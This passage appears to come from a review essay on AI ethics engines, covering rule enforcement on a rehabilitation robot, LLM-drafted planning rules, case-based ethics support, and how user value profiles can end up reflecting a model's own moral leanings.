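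Even if none of 100 test verdicts changes, the true rate of change could still be about 3%, because a 3% rate would produce no changes in 100 cases about one time in 20 (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). For an engine that judges a million events a day, 3% is 30,000 verdicts. If none of 300 test verdicts changes, the same calculation gives a rate of about 1%.

These methods show what the verdicts depend on and whether they have changed, but somebody has to supply a standard before anyone can check whether the verdicts are right.

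### Rules with exceptions

SLEEC rules (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) are written in the form "if this, do that, unless...", and people agree on them before the system runs. For *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues built a program that enforces such rules on a robot while it works. The program monitors the robot's situation, finds the rules that apply and overrides the robot's plans when necessary. Inverardi, one of the researchers, also worked on the Exosoul interpreter test.

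Their example is a robot in a rehabilitation centre that guides diabetic patients through exercise and meals. It has nine rules. One of them, slightly reworded, covers a patient who is not exercising during a training session:

- **If** the patient is not exercising, show the next exercise after one minute,
- **unless** they did too few repetitions: then encourage them,
- **unless** the robot has already encouraged them: then ask on the screen how they want to go on,
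- **unless** the exercises have caused a physical problem: then suspend the session and alert the nurse.

The exceptions form a chain. In the researchers' formal version, an exception counts only if the opening condition and every earlier exception also hold. The robot goes down the list until it reaches a condition that is false, and carries out the instruction just before it:

| Too few repetitions? | Already encouraged? | Physical problem? | Robot's action |
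|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Next exercise after one minute |
| Yes | No | No | Encourage |
| Yes | Yes | No | Ask on the screen |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Suspend and alert the nurse |
| Yes | No | Yes | Encourage |
| No | No | Yes | Next exercise after one minute |

The last two rows are alarming. A patient who hurts a knee but finishes every repetition gets another exercise a minute later. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order to avoid needless interruptions, and they leave severe problems to the robot's main program. But a nurse who read the rule would probably expect the exception for injuries to take priority whenever it applied. If the mealtime rule is read the same way, the robot alerts a nurse to a risk of dangerously low blood sugar only when the patient is in REM sleep, and if the patient is awake, it only gives a reminder to eat.

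Another rule appears to contain a mistake. If the room is too warm for a patient who wants privacy, the robot should ask permission to keep the door open. But the last exception, as printed, has the robot do nothing if it has not yet asked, so it would ask only patients it had already asked. The intended condition is presumably the opposite, and the working code may be correct.

These problems count for written rules as much as against them, because anyone who knows how the exceptions work can find such problems in a few minutes without running the robot, and can fix them by reordering or rewriting a line. Rules also identify the cause of an action more reliably than rationales do. If the log records that the robot applied the exception for too few repetitions, that exception is the reason for what it did, and the same conditions will produce the same action next time.

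In the main evaluation, the researchers generated 750 random combinations of conditions, and the program selected the expected action every time. It took 76.1 milliseconds on average and at most 104. The expected actions came from the rules themselves, so the test is good evidence that the program follows its rules. De Sanctis and colleagues draw the much stronger conclusion that the program ensures adherence to ethical principles, but a faulty rule would pass the same test as long as the program followed it.

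Speed should not be an obstacle. The time to evaluate the rules grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses (opening conditions and exceptions), so doubling the clauses roughly quadrupled the time. But the researchers tested artificial sets of up to 1,200 clauses, while the largest published set they used for comparison has 39 rules with one or two clauses each.

### Who decides that the room is too warm?

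A rule can only be as reliable as the conditions that trigger it. The robot's code defines "too warm" as 26°C or more. That may be the wrong number for somebody who is exercising, but it is written down, and a doctor can object to it. Other conditions have no obvious number, such as whether a patient is "particularly distressed", cares about privacy, or has a physical problem that the exercises caused. In the 750 tests, the researchers fed the conditions to the program directly, so the robot did not have to detect them. They also showed one rule working on a real humanoid robot, but this demonstration did not measure how well the robot recognises pain.

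A system could use a language model to recognise distress from what a patient says. It would then depend on interpretation again, with the same doubts about wording, repeatability and rationales, but the model would be answering a narrower question. Two nurses can watch a recording and say whether a patient seems distressed, and an auditor can compare the model's answers with theirs. Answers to "is this morally acceptable?" are harder to compare, because the nurses may disagree about ethics as well as about what they saw.

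People also have to interpret the rules when they write them. De Sanctis and colleagues interviewed four experts, all of whom had published on SLEEC rules, and revised the rules as they went. One rule stops the robot from sharing a patient's data without consent. Two experts thought this protected the patient's autonomy, while one thought it merely reflected a legal requirement. The researchers chose the legal interpretation. The robot behaves the same either way, but the rule's purpose will matter to anyone who later wants to weaken it. No patients or clinicians took part in the interviews.

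The biggest weakness of written rules is that they may not cover every case. De Sanctis and colleagues assume that the rule set is complete, so they count the system as being in an ethically respectful state when no rule applies. They acknowledge that an incomplete set can leave the system stuck in an unethical state. In a log, a problem the rules didn't foresee would look the same as no problem at all.

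A rule for the traveller's cookies might be to reject optional cookies whenever a site asks for consent, unless the booking fails without them, in which case the software asks the user. This rule is easy to check and would handle most banners. It doesn't cover a site that offers a cheaper fare in exchange for tracking, and somebody still has to decide whether advertising cookies count as "optional" when a banner lists them under "legitimate interest".

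### Letting a model draft the rules

*Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) uses a language model to write the rules and leaves the decisions to ordinary software. The prototype works with a planner, a program that finds a sequence of actions to reach a goal. The user describes the problem and names some general principles, such as beneficence or privacy. The model drafts specific rules, with a reason for each. The user can add, delete or rewrite rules, and rates the importance of the ethical features in each from 1 to 5. The model then turns the rules into code, which the user checks before the planner runs.

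The drafting is useful because one principle can require different actions in different circumstances. A self-driving car might be justified in taking an unauthorised shortcut for a passenger who urgently needs a doctor, but not for one on a leisure trip. A model can quickly suggest many such cases, which a person would have to think of one by one.

This helps an auditor mainly because the model does its interpreting before the planner runs, when a person can still catch mistakes. The user can delete a bad rule, so it doesn't matter much whether the model's explanation for it was faithful. The prototype also displays two plans side by side, one with the ethical rules and one without. Because only the rules change, an auditor can see what difference they make to the actions without having to set up the comparison.

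Zhong and colleagues admit that the numbers are modest. In an earlier test with a version of DeepSeek R1, the generated rules scored 0.82 on a measure of sentence similarity, and code generation succeeded 82.2% of the time. A rule that runs but means the wrong thing is more dangerous than failed code generation, because the failure is visible. Similarity scores are a poor safeguard against such rules, since "share the data" and "do not share the data" differ by only two words.

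Checking the rules also requires users to read PDDL, a specialised language for planning problems, and Zhong and colleagues recognise that the domain experts they have in mind probably can't read it. A doctor could approve the rules in English but would have to trust somebody else, or the model, to confirm that the code means the same thing.

The rules also apply to only one planning problem, with its own starting state and assumptions. That is reasonable for a rescue robot, where an hour of checking may cover many missions, but users won't go through four pages of forms for each cookie banner. The translation to code also turns the rules into penalties on actions, so a rule makes the planner less likely to choose an action but doesn't necessarily rule it out. A user who wants an outright ban would need to check that no plan's benefits could outweigh the penalty.

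### Comparing a case with codes and precedents

Professional ethics committees judge hard cases by comparing them with a written code and with earlier decisions. *ProEthica* (Rauch and Weber, 2026) presents software that helps them do this. A language model reads a description of a case and extracts nine kinds of item, including roles, obligations, actions and events. Formal definitions limit what can count as each kind. The software then looks for conflicts between the items and for similar past cases.

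The worked example is a decision by the US National Society of Professional Engineers about an engineer who used AI in design work. The model extracted the items in three passes, and a user reviewed the results after each one. The user edited five definitions, approved three new categories and corrected one causal chain. The software then identified two conflicts between obligations, including one between delivering on time and validating the design. It also listed five things the engineer could have done instead, such as hiring a specialist, and 23 similar precedents for comparison.

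This gives an auditor far more to check than a one-sentence rationale does. The software records where each item came from, so someone who disagrees with the analysis can look for the item that caused the problem. Even the published example allows some checking. Rauch and Weber give the total number of items as 134, but the three passes in their table add up to 133 (49 + 74 + 10). The difference is trivial, but readers can spot it only because the intermediate results are published.

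The checking is also a lot of work, and it doesn't remove the model's judgement. If the model decides that an engineer "lacks AI competence", it has largely decided that the engineer should not have certified the design. A user who accepts this item without returning to the original text lets the model decide the central question of the case.

*A case-based methodology for computational support of professional ethics evaluation* (Rauch, 2026) reports two tests of ProEthica. In one, the system was better than a text-similarity search at finding the precedents that expert boards had cited. This is a good test because the boards chose their citations without the software's help. In the other, evaluators with engineering training judged all five of its ways of presenting a case helpful. That is weaker evidence, since a clear presentation can be helpful and still wrong. Neither test measured whether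 people reach better decisions with the software.

ProEthica depends on a profession having a code of ethics and published rulings. Engineering has both, and Rauch and Weber plan to extend the system to medicine and law. An ethical profile, however, mostly covers soft ethics, and no board has ruled on questions such as whether a tired traveller should have looked harder for the "reject" button. The closest precedent would be what the same traveller did on other websites.

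## Can the engine learn the ethics of an individual user?

When no code or precedent covers a choice, the user is the best guide to what they would want. Software can adapt an engine to one person in three ways. At the cookie banner, it could put a statement of the traveller's values in the prompt, such as "this user values privacy over convenience". It could show the model the traveller's last 20 cookie choices and have it infer the pattern. Or it could fit a small statistical model to those choices to predict the click, and use the language model only to describe the banner.

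Recent models follow stated values fairly well, but in the main test so far they did badly at inferring values from past choices. A small statistical model did much better with the same information.

### Values written into the prompt

In *Ethical Reasoning over Moral Alignment*, Rao, Khandelwal and colleagues (2023) argued that a general-purpose model should reason from whatever "ethical policy" the developer or user puts in the prompt, and that developers should not train it to hold one set of values. People in many cultures use the same model, its training data over-represents some of their values, and applications have conflicting needs. For example, a model that ends every rude conversation would be useless for customer service.

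A policy ranks values and can be more or less detailed. In one dilemma from Rao and colleagues, Monica did most of the work on a research paper, and her friend Aisha asks to be named first author because it would help her PhD applications. The most abstract policy is "loyalty over objective impartiality". A more detailed one puts loyalty to a friend above professional impartiality, and the most detailed one mentions Aisha and the norms of scientific publishing. More detail makes a policy easier to apply but limits it to fewer cases, so Rao and colleagues favour the middle level. If a policy doesn't settle a dilemma, they want the model to answer that it can't decide.

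The researchers tested five OpenAI models on four dilemmas, with 18 policies for each. GPT-4 gave the expected answer 93.3% of the time and GPT-3.5 Turbo 68.1%. These models are long out of date, and the test had two weaknesses. The researchers wrote the expected answers themselves, and the best of five human annotators matched only 51 of the 72. "Can't decide" was never the expected answer, so the test could not show whether a model recognises when a policy is too vague. An engine needs this ability because no profile covers every case, and it should escalate those that aren't covered.

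*DailyDilemmas* (2024) reported that prompt instructions were generally ineffective at changing GPT-4 Turbo's values. The model already favoured openness and respect over authority and control, and instructions supporting either side strengthened that preference.

Newer models do better. Agarwal and Choudhury (2026), in *Geometry of Values*, gave GPT-5 mini dilemmas in which two values conflict, first without guidance and then with an instruction to always put one value above the other. The table shows how often it chose the option that fits each ranking:

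| Ranking | English, no instruction | English, instructed | Hindi, no instruction | Hindi, instructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty over justice | 57% | 86% | 65% | 62% |
| Justice over honesty | 43% | 73% | 36% | 57% |
| Justice over autonomy | 70% | 99% | 74% | 96% |
| Autonomy over justice | 31% | 99% | 27% | 88% |
| Autonomy over honesty | 30% | 98% | 27% | 75% |
| Honesty over autonomy | 70% | 95% | 73% | 90% |

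In English, one sentence raised the share of choices for autonomy over justice from 31% to 99%, so Agarwal and Choudhury's conclusion that instructions alone cannot overturn entrenched biases seems too pessimistic for that language. The Hindi results are worse, but the researchers used machine translation, which may account for some of the difference.

The conflict between honesty and justice was hard even in English, perhaps because the model's interpretation of "justice" differed from the researchers'. In the paper's example, a teenager knows that a younger sibling is lying about homework. The story presents keeping the secret as the fair choice, but the researchers' explanation lists it under autonomy. Two very small Llama models trained on thousands of the labelled dilemmas matched the labels more than 98% of the time, so the labels follow some pattern, but GPT-5 mini could not infer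 it from the word "justice". A user who tells the software "I put justice first" may have the same problem, which is a good reason to write profiles at Rao and colleagues' middle level of detail.

Training a model for each user would avoid the vague words, but no user will label thousands of dilemmas. Agarwal and Choudhury found a shortcut for reversing a preference, which was to isolate the part of the trained model's weights that held it and subtract that part. But when they tried to combine a preference for honesty over justice with one for justice over autonomy to get honesty over autonomy, the resulting models answered almost at random. Each pair of values would therefore need its own training. A prompt used in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) gives the model a profile of 60 values, each with an importance from 0 to 1, and training a model on that many values would mean covering 1,770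 pairs.

The choice of model also matters. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) had 15 models answer a moral questionnaire while playing various characters. The amount by which answers changed between characters differed by a factor of only 1.6 across the models. But how consistently a model answered as the same character varied more than tenfold, and the model family (Claude, Gemini, GPT and so on) explained almost all of this variation. A developer should therefore check that a model gives the same answer twice for the same profile, as well as different answers for different profiles.

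Further training can damage a model's ability to follow a profile. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards one side of a disagreement about values, such as individualism over collectivism. At the start, all three models could follow either side. As training went on, they increasingly chose the trained side even when the prompt asked for the other, and lost the ability to tell which answer matched the other side.

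The damage was reversible. Dierking and colleagues took Llama models whose scores on both abilities had fallen close to zero and trained them only to identify which answer fits which view. Both scores rose above 90%, while the models mostly kept their trained preference when the prompt mentioned no view. The original training was deliberately one-sided, so the results don't describe commercial models in general. But a company that trains an engine on its own code of ethics would be doing something similar, so it should check afterwards that the engine can still follow a user who disagrees with the code.

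### Twenty choices as examples

People often can't describe their values, so it would be convenient for the engine to infer them from past behaviour. Dickerson and colleagues tested this with the 132 people whose kidney choices they had used for fine-tuning. They showed a language model 20 of one person's 40 choices and asked it to predict the other 20 as if it were that person. For comparison, they also had the model predict without seeing any choices, and they fitted two simple statistical models to the same 20 choices from each person.

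| Model | Correct without examples | Correct with 20 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.5% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64.2% | 64.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 59.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.2% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 57.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 59.9% | 54.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53.5% | 51.0% |
| Decision tree | – | 76.6% |
| Small neural network | – | 82.4% |

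With the examples, four language models improved and four got worse. Their average score went from 58.6% to 58.4%, compared with 50% for guessing, so the examples did not help overall.

The neural network scored 82.4%, so 20 choices do contain enough information about a person, but the language models did not use it. They may have been unable to work out a person's priorities from rows of numbers, or they may have kept to their own priorities. The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained almost six points, which is some reason to expect more from current models, and repeating the test on them would be inexpensive.

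*Echoes of Deeds* (2026) reports that a moral history in the prompt can shift a model's later choices. But a model can be influenced by a person's history without predicting that person correctly. GPT-4o's predictions also changed, and became less accurate.

The kidney study also helps to show how much of a person's ethics is individual. Dickerson and colleagues fitted the same kind of network to everyone's choices together, without information about who made each one, and it predicted 76.6% of the choices they had held back for testing. The personal networks did about six percentage points better, although the researchers tested them on a somewhat different set of choices. So in this experiment, most of what was predictable about a person was shared with everyone else, and a personal profile added a modest amount.

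Individual differences mattered more when people could also choose to flip a coin. The network fitted to everyone then scored 66.6%, while the personal networks scored 76.1%. People probably differ a good deal in how readily they refuse to choose, and a few examples reveal this habit. A user's profile could record it to help predict when that user wants the software to ask.

### A separate model for each user

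Somebody had already turned each patient into three numbers, which made the neural network's task easier in one respect. The network could not have read a cookie banner, but a language model could. An obvious design is therefore to have the language model answer factual questions (is there a "reject" button, and would refusing cost money?) and pass the answers to a small model fitted to the user, so that the language model would not need to judge whether the click was acceptable.

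Dickerson and colleagues did not test this combination, and mistakes in reading the situation would bring the accuracy below 82.4%. Someone must also choose the questions. If the list doesn't ask whether the traveller was in a hurry, the small model cannot learn that hurry matters, however much data it is trained on.

Earlier work from the Exosoul project also had some success applying statistical models of this kind to privacy settings. In *Leveraging Privacy Profiles to Empower Users in the Digital Society*, Di Ruscio, Inverardi and colleagues (2022) reused data from a study of a fitness app. An algorithm grouped the users as inattentive, attentive or solicitous, according to how much they cared about privacy. A recommender then suggested the settings that similar users in the same group had chosen.

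When the recommender was given a tenth of a user's settings, at best 70% of its suggestions were right, rising to 85% when it was given half. That is encouraging, but the researchers did not compare it with suggesting the most popular settings to everybody. Given how well the shared network did on kidneys, the results might have been close.

The researchers concluded that a small set of general questions about privacy is enough to sort users, so one questionnaire could serve many apps. Their measurements don't support this very well. Questions about the app produced tighter groups than general questions did, though adding six questions about the app that would also apply to other apps helped. The study did not test which kind of question leads to better recommendations, which matters more than how tight the groups are.

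A more robust finding is that users' descriptions of themselves corresponded poorly to their answers. Each user had picked one of four labels, such as "unconcerned" or "fence-sitter". A neural network could hardly predict the labels from the answers, and 96.2% of users closely matched another user who had picked a different label. Di Ruscio and colleagues took this to mean that people misjudge their own attitudes, but the labels may just be vague. Either way, an engine would not learn much from a profile that begins "I am a fence-sitter about privacy".

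### Values the user never mentioned

A useful profile has to cover situations that the user has not yet met. *ExpertIVS* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 480 people from 12 countries who had answered the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire. Fourteen copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash, each prompted to act as a sociologist with one specialism, summarised each person's answers on topics such as religion, migration and ethics. The summaries together formed a profile, which a language model then used to answer the survey as that person.

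The model gave answers in the right range 90.8% of the time. The profile had been written from the same answers used to score the model, so this figure shows only that the summaries preserved most of them.

In a harder test, Wang and colleagues removed one topic from a person's profile and had the model predict the person's answers on that topic from the rest of the profile. Accuracy fell to 57.4%. Three simpler methods, including pasting the raw questions and answers into the prompt, scored between 52.1% and 54.5%. On ethical values, the new method scored 67.3% and the others scored between 63.7% and 66.7%. Two of the three simpler methods were tested on only 60 of the 480 people, so gaps of a point or two are weak evidence of a real difference.

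This improvement is real but small, and it was uneven, at 13.7 points over the main comparison method in Britain and 0.1 in Egypt. Removing age, country and other background facts from the profile lowered average accuracy to 54.8%, so some of the accuracy came from knowing what sort of person was answering. Topics on which people mostly agree were also easier to predict. A useful baseline would have been to predict the most common answer in each person's country, which needs no profile.

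These results suggest keeping profile entries narrow. If a person's background and views on a dozen topics poorly predict their view on another, software should not infer from a traveller's cookie choices whether they would donate to Wikipedia.

### When the user's answers change

No method can predict a person's moral judgements perfectly, because people don't always give the same answer to the same question. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people the same questions about who should receive a kidney in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, with 82 participants, people gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time in clear cases, but only about 87% of the time in contested ones.

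A program that knew everybody's usual answers would therefore still be wrong about 13% of the time in those contested cases. Copying a single earlier answer is worse, because that answer may have been a slip. If someone gives their usual answer 87% of the time, two of their answers to the same case match only about 77% of the time (0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 0.77). The personal networks' 82.4% came from different cases, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but users' inconsistency probably caused some of the networks' errors.

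Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people over three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answer to the same case 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. They also fitted a model to each person's answers in each session. The longer the gap between two sessions, the less the two models matched. For the least consistent people, predictions also got worse over time.

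Some participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients, while others seemed to vary at random. Random variation should not change a profile. A shift to simpler rules is harder to interpret, because someone who has compared 200 pairs of patients may have worked out what matters to them or may be bored, and their answers could look the same either way. Keswani and colleagues ask whether software should then follow the earlier preference, the later one, an average or none of these, and they think the answer depends on why the person changed. Software can't infer the reason from the choices alone, so it has to ask the person.

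The engine can at least avoid mistaking slips for changes of mind. Suppose a profile has 20 entries about contested choices, each recording the user's usual answer, and the software asks about each one again. With a slip rate of 13%, a user whose values have not changed would still seem to have changed on two or three of them (20 × 0.13 = 2.6). If the software replaces an entry only after two contrary answers on different days, the expected number of false changes falls to about 0.3, assuming the slips are independent. This doubles the questions for those entries, but clear cases hardly need rechecking.

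Neither study supports a particular expiry date for a profile, such as six months or a year, because both covered only about two weeks. Until someone runs a longer study, it is better to ask the user again in response to events than on a fixed schedule. The software should ask when the user overrides a decision, when a situation differs from the stored ones in some important way, or when the prediction is close to even. It should also store the date and the original choice with each entry. If the traveller starts rejecting cookies after a data breach, the software can give the newer choices more weight or refit the model without the old ones.

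## Can a user's profile end up recording the model's morals?

Asking users again about old entries helps when a user has changed, but not when the engine misreads the user in the same way every time. A profile can therefore be recent and consistent but still wrong. If the errors follow the model's moral stance, the profile will partly describe the model.

Users who regularly see how the engine interprets their behaviour may also start to adopt the model's morals. A user's profile would then match the model's morals and be accurate, but only because the user had changed to fit it.

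### One click, several motives

The traveller who accepted all cookies may not care about privacy, may have been in a hurry, or may have been misled by the banner. Only the first explanation is clearly about the traveller's values, since the hurry may have been limited to that morning and the website is responsible for the banner. The engine picks one explanation, and the profile stores it as a fact about the user.

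Migliarini and colleagues expect that "interpretive patterns accumulate into dynamic profiles", and suggest building an "ethical memory" from patterns in the explanations. But the models wrote those explanations, so the patterns come at least partly from the models. In the postal clerk scenario, for example, a profile based on the models' most common theory would describe the helper as someone who cares about outcomes, while one based on the experts' choice would describe the same helper as someone of good character.

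In the 16-model study, the chosen theory is only a way to judge the act, and the researchers don't present it as the person's motive. That works for a single verdict, but a profile is supposed to reflect how the user would act, so the software eventually has to treat the engine's labels as evidence about the user.

### How a consequence-minded user comes to look dutiful

A small example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. Suppose a user does 50% of their morally significant acts because of the consequences, 30% out of duty and 20% from character (because that is the kind of person they want to be). These motives correspond to the three theories in the Exosoul prompt. The engine labels each act with one motive, and it leans towards duty. The table below is its confusion matrix, which gives the share of each true category that receives each label:

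| Engine's label | Acts done for consequences | Acts done from duty | Acts done from character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences | 60% | 10% | 20% |
| Duty | 30% | 80% | 40% |
| Character | 10% | 10% | 40% |

The share of all acts that the engine labels "consequences" is 0.6 × 50% + 0.1 × 30% + 0.2 × 20% = 37%. The same calculation gives 47% for duty and 16% for character. The profile therefore records 37/47/16 instead of the true 50/30/20, and a user who thinks most often about consequences appears to be driven by duty.

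A second user, whose true motives are 20/60/20, gets a profile of 22/62/16, which is nearly right because this user happens to share the engine's leaning. The two users' true motives differ by 30 percentage points on consequences, but their profiles differ by only 15. The engine has misdescribed the first user and made the two look more alike than they are.

Collecting more data doesn't help. After 100 acts, the first user's recorded share for consequences would typically fall within 5 points of 37%, and after 10,000 acts within half a point. It would never approach 50%. In matrix form, the calculation is recorded = M × true, where M is the table above:

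```
| 0.37 |   | 0.6  0.1  0.2 |   | 0.5 |
| 0.47 | = | 0.3  0.8  0.4 | × | 0.3 |
| 0.16 |   | 0.1  0.1  0.4 |   | 0.2 |
```

The number of acts doesn't appear in this equation. More acts reduce the random variation around the recorded figures, but M stays the same.

### Can the software correct the error?

Software that knew M could reverse the calculation. Multiplying the recorded profile by the inverse matrix, M⁻¹, turns 37/47/16 back into 50/30/20.

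The profile alone isn't enough to estimate M, though, because a perfect engine would also record 37/47/16 for a user whose motives really were in those proportions. Estimating M requires running the engine on acts with known motives and counting how it labels them.

Users' own stated reasons are the best available source for those motives. The 2023 Exosoul questionnaire already collects them for each choice, so a developer could run the engine on descriptions of the same choices and compare its output with the users' reasons. De Ninno and colleagues also infer moral profiles from people's choices, how they narrate those choices, and how they justify them. People can be wrong about why they did something, or may prefer a flattering reason. But those errors come from the user, whereas using another model's labels as the standard could build that model's stance into the correction.

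Even with a good estimate of M, the correction magnifies random error. In this example, the corrected share for character equals (10 × recorded share − 1) / 3, so an error of one point in the recorded share becomes more than three points in the corrected share. The corrected figure of 20% would have a standard error of about 12 points with 100 acts and about 4 points with 1,000. The developer would also need to re-estimate M after changing the model or the prompt, and M may differ between cookie banners and donations, or between users.

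For some acts, no correction is possible. The sentence "A traveler accepts all cookies when buying a flight online" is the same whether the traveller was hurried, indifferent or misled, so the engine's probability of giving each label is the same in all three cases. The columns of M are then identical, so M has no inverse. The columns in the invented example can differ only if people with different motives tend to do different things, or if the descriptions contain clues about motive. Without such clues, two users who do the same things for different reasons get the same profile, and the stored motives are only the model's interpretation of those acts. To distinguish these users, the software would have to ask for the reason at the time or keep more of the context.

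### What morals could a model pass on?

The leaning towards duty in the example is invented, but there is good evidence that real models have moral leanings, some of which are common to most of the models tested.

Moral foundations theory is one way to describe a model's morals. It sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (also called purity). In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025) asked eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, to rank the five. Five models ranked them in the order above. Claude and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick swapped loyalty and authority, and Gemini put fairness before care. All eight put sanctity last.

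A ranking is only a self-description, and the models' self-descriptions tended to be generous. On a well-known six-stage scale of moral development, the models placed most of their own reasoning in the top two stages but spread human reasoning more widely. Neuman and colleagues treat this as a finding about how models present themselves.

Judgements of particular acts are better evidence. Oliver, Crawley and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, had GPT-4, Claude, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3, Mistral and DeepSeek V3 rate 90 short scenarios five times each, from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). Each scenario described a breach of one moral foundation. Breaches of fairness averaged 2.86 and breaches of loyalty 1.50. Every model rated breaches of care and fairness as worse than breaches of loyalty, authority and sanctity, with gaps from 0.53 points (Grok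 3) to 0.93 (Claude). The study did not compare these ratings with people's, so part of the gap may arise because the fairness scenarios describe worse behaviour.

*Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used 5,728 real dilemmas from Reddit advice forums, such as whether to move to a city or stay in a small town. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash each had to choose one of two options. The researchers sorted the values behind the options into four groups and counted how often each model favoured each group when it conflicted with another. All three models favoured "benevolence and connection" least often, significantly less than "exploration and growth", "achievement and impact" or "security and stability". Again, the study had no human comparison, so the result does not show that the models favour connection less than people do.

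The models also share a tendency to rank moderate, context-sensitive answers highest. Tzachristas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Aristotelian Virtue Profiling of LLMs through Ethical Dilemmas*, had nine model families rank five possible responses to each of seven everyday dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's spreadsheet error. They scored each ranking by its similarity to one that orders the responses by how well each expresses a given virtue. An identical ranking scores 100, a reversed one 0, and random rankings average 50.

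| Virtue | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical wisdom | 90.4 | 87.4 (Llama) | 93.4 (Qwen) |
| Truthfulness | 82.3 | 78.8 (DeepSeek) | 86.0 (Claude) |
| Justice | 80.5 | 74.1 (DeepSeek) | 83.8 (MiniMax) |
| Courage | 78.0 | 72.1 (DeepSeek) | 83.1 (Claude) |
| Temperance | 76.9 | 72.0 (MiniMax) | 82.3 (GPT) |

The models scored high on practical wisdom and differed least on it, while they differed most on courage, temperance and justice. Claude, MiniMax and Llama had the three highest scores on courage and the three lowest on temperance, apparently because speaking up at once often conflicts with holding back. Swapping two neighbouring responses in a perfect ranking lowers the score by 5 points, so the 11-point gap on courage equals roughly two such swaps per dilemma.

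Rankings were fairly stable when the researchers repeated the questionnaire (90.3% on their consistency scale), so the largest gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. The scoring key is less well supported. More than 100 people checked each ordering and at least 95% confirmed it, but they saw the proposed ordering first, which may have made them more likely to agree.

The other studies also found differences between models. Oliver and colleagues found that DeepSeek V3 gave the harshest judgements overall (2.69) and Gemini 2.0 Flash the most lenient (2.10), and that the models differed most on the group of foundations that includes sanctity. In the eight-model comparison, every model would excuse a man who steals a drug to save his wife's life. But six models refused to push one person off a footbridge to save five, while Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed and Mistral Medium 3.1 declined to choose. When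 a lifeboat had one place too few, four models left the artist behind, three left the grandmother, and Claude Opus 4.1 left the sailor.

*Mapping Moral Reasoning in LLMs* (Mahajan, 2025) found a similar mixture in three open-weight models. QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 32B put most emphasis on protecting individuals, while Gemma 3 27B put slightly more on preventing immediate harm. All three gave very little attention to risks to whole systems.

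A user's profile could depend on which model a developer chose, particularly for acts involving courage, restraint or sanctity. Moral leanings that models share are harder to notice, because they may remain when the developer switches models.

### From a model's preferences to its labels

These studies mostly measure what a model prefers, whereas an engine that builds a profile has to identify what somebody else cared about. A model that gives loyalty little weight might still recognise a loyal act, just as an atheist can recognise that somebody is praying.

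Oliver and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. Their models gave a one-sentence reason for each rating, and a program sorted the reasons by moral foundation. The program assigned the reason to the scenario's intended foundation about 82% of the time for care and fairness, but only 46% for loyalty and 32% for sanctity. These results look like part of a real confusion matrix, in which models condemn a disloyal or degrading act on some other ground.

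The figures are hard to trust. The paper also reports that the sorting method recognised at least 88.8% of the reasons for every foundation, including 93% for sanctity, but it gives overall accuracies of 62% to 76% for the six models. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the rates for the separate foundations, so it can't be lower than all of them. Even if the low figures are correct, the sorting program may have caused some of the errors, not the models.

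The Reddit study depended on the same kind of labelling. GPT-4o named the main value behind each option in one to four words. Two of the researchers then reviewed 800 of the labels and accepted 92% as appropriate. That shows the labels were plausible, but several labels can fit the same act, and nobody checked them with the people who wrote the posts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a single option may express several values, although their method allowed only one.

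A better test would compare a profile with the person it describes. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people chat for about a month with "Day", a friendly chatbot built on Claude Sonnet 4. The participants also completed a 57-item questionnaire covering 19 values, such as tradition, achievement and self-direction. A language model then answered the same questionnaire on each person's behalf, using only their chats.

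On a six-point scale, the model matched the person's answer exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. Random guessing would match exactly 17% of the time and come within one point 33% to 50% of the time, so the model did better than chance, but not well enough to answer on anyone's behalf. The model's answers were about as consistent with one another as people's were (a median of 0.78 on a standard reliability measure, against 0.72 for people), so a developer who checked only for consistency would not have noticed how often the model was wrong.

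The model also tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition, as one would expect if it filled gaps with the preferences found in the other studies. But the participants were in their twenties and were chatting with a stranger about work, games and recipes, so they may have given more evidence of independence than of tradition. In one case, the model inferred that a participant was indifferent to their country's security because the subject had never come up in the chats.

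Missing information is a problem for value profiles generally. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) describes them as guesses and warns that a model may assign a value arbitrarily when it lacks information. If the guesses were truly arbitrary, they would partly cancel out over many entries, but a model that always guessed the same way would produce a bias.

One could test these explanations by giving the same chats to several models whose stances are known to differ. If each model's errors leaned towards its own preferences, the models would be the cause. If all the models made the same errors, the cause could be either gaps in the chats or a leaning the models share.

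### When users move towards the model

An engine could also change the user's morals. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in two experiments led from Cambridge. They built two versions of GPT-4o, one that argued from deontological principles and one from utilitarian principles.

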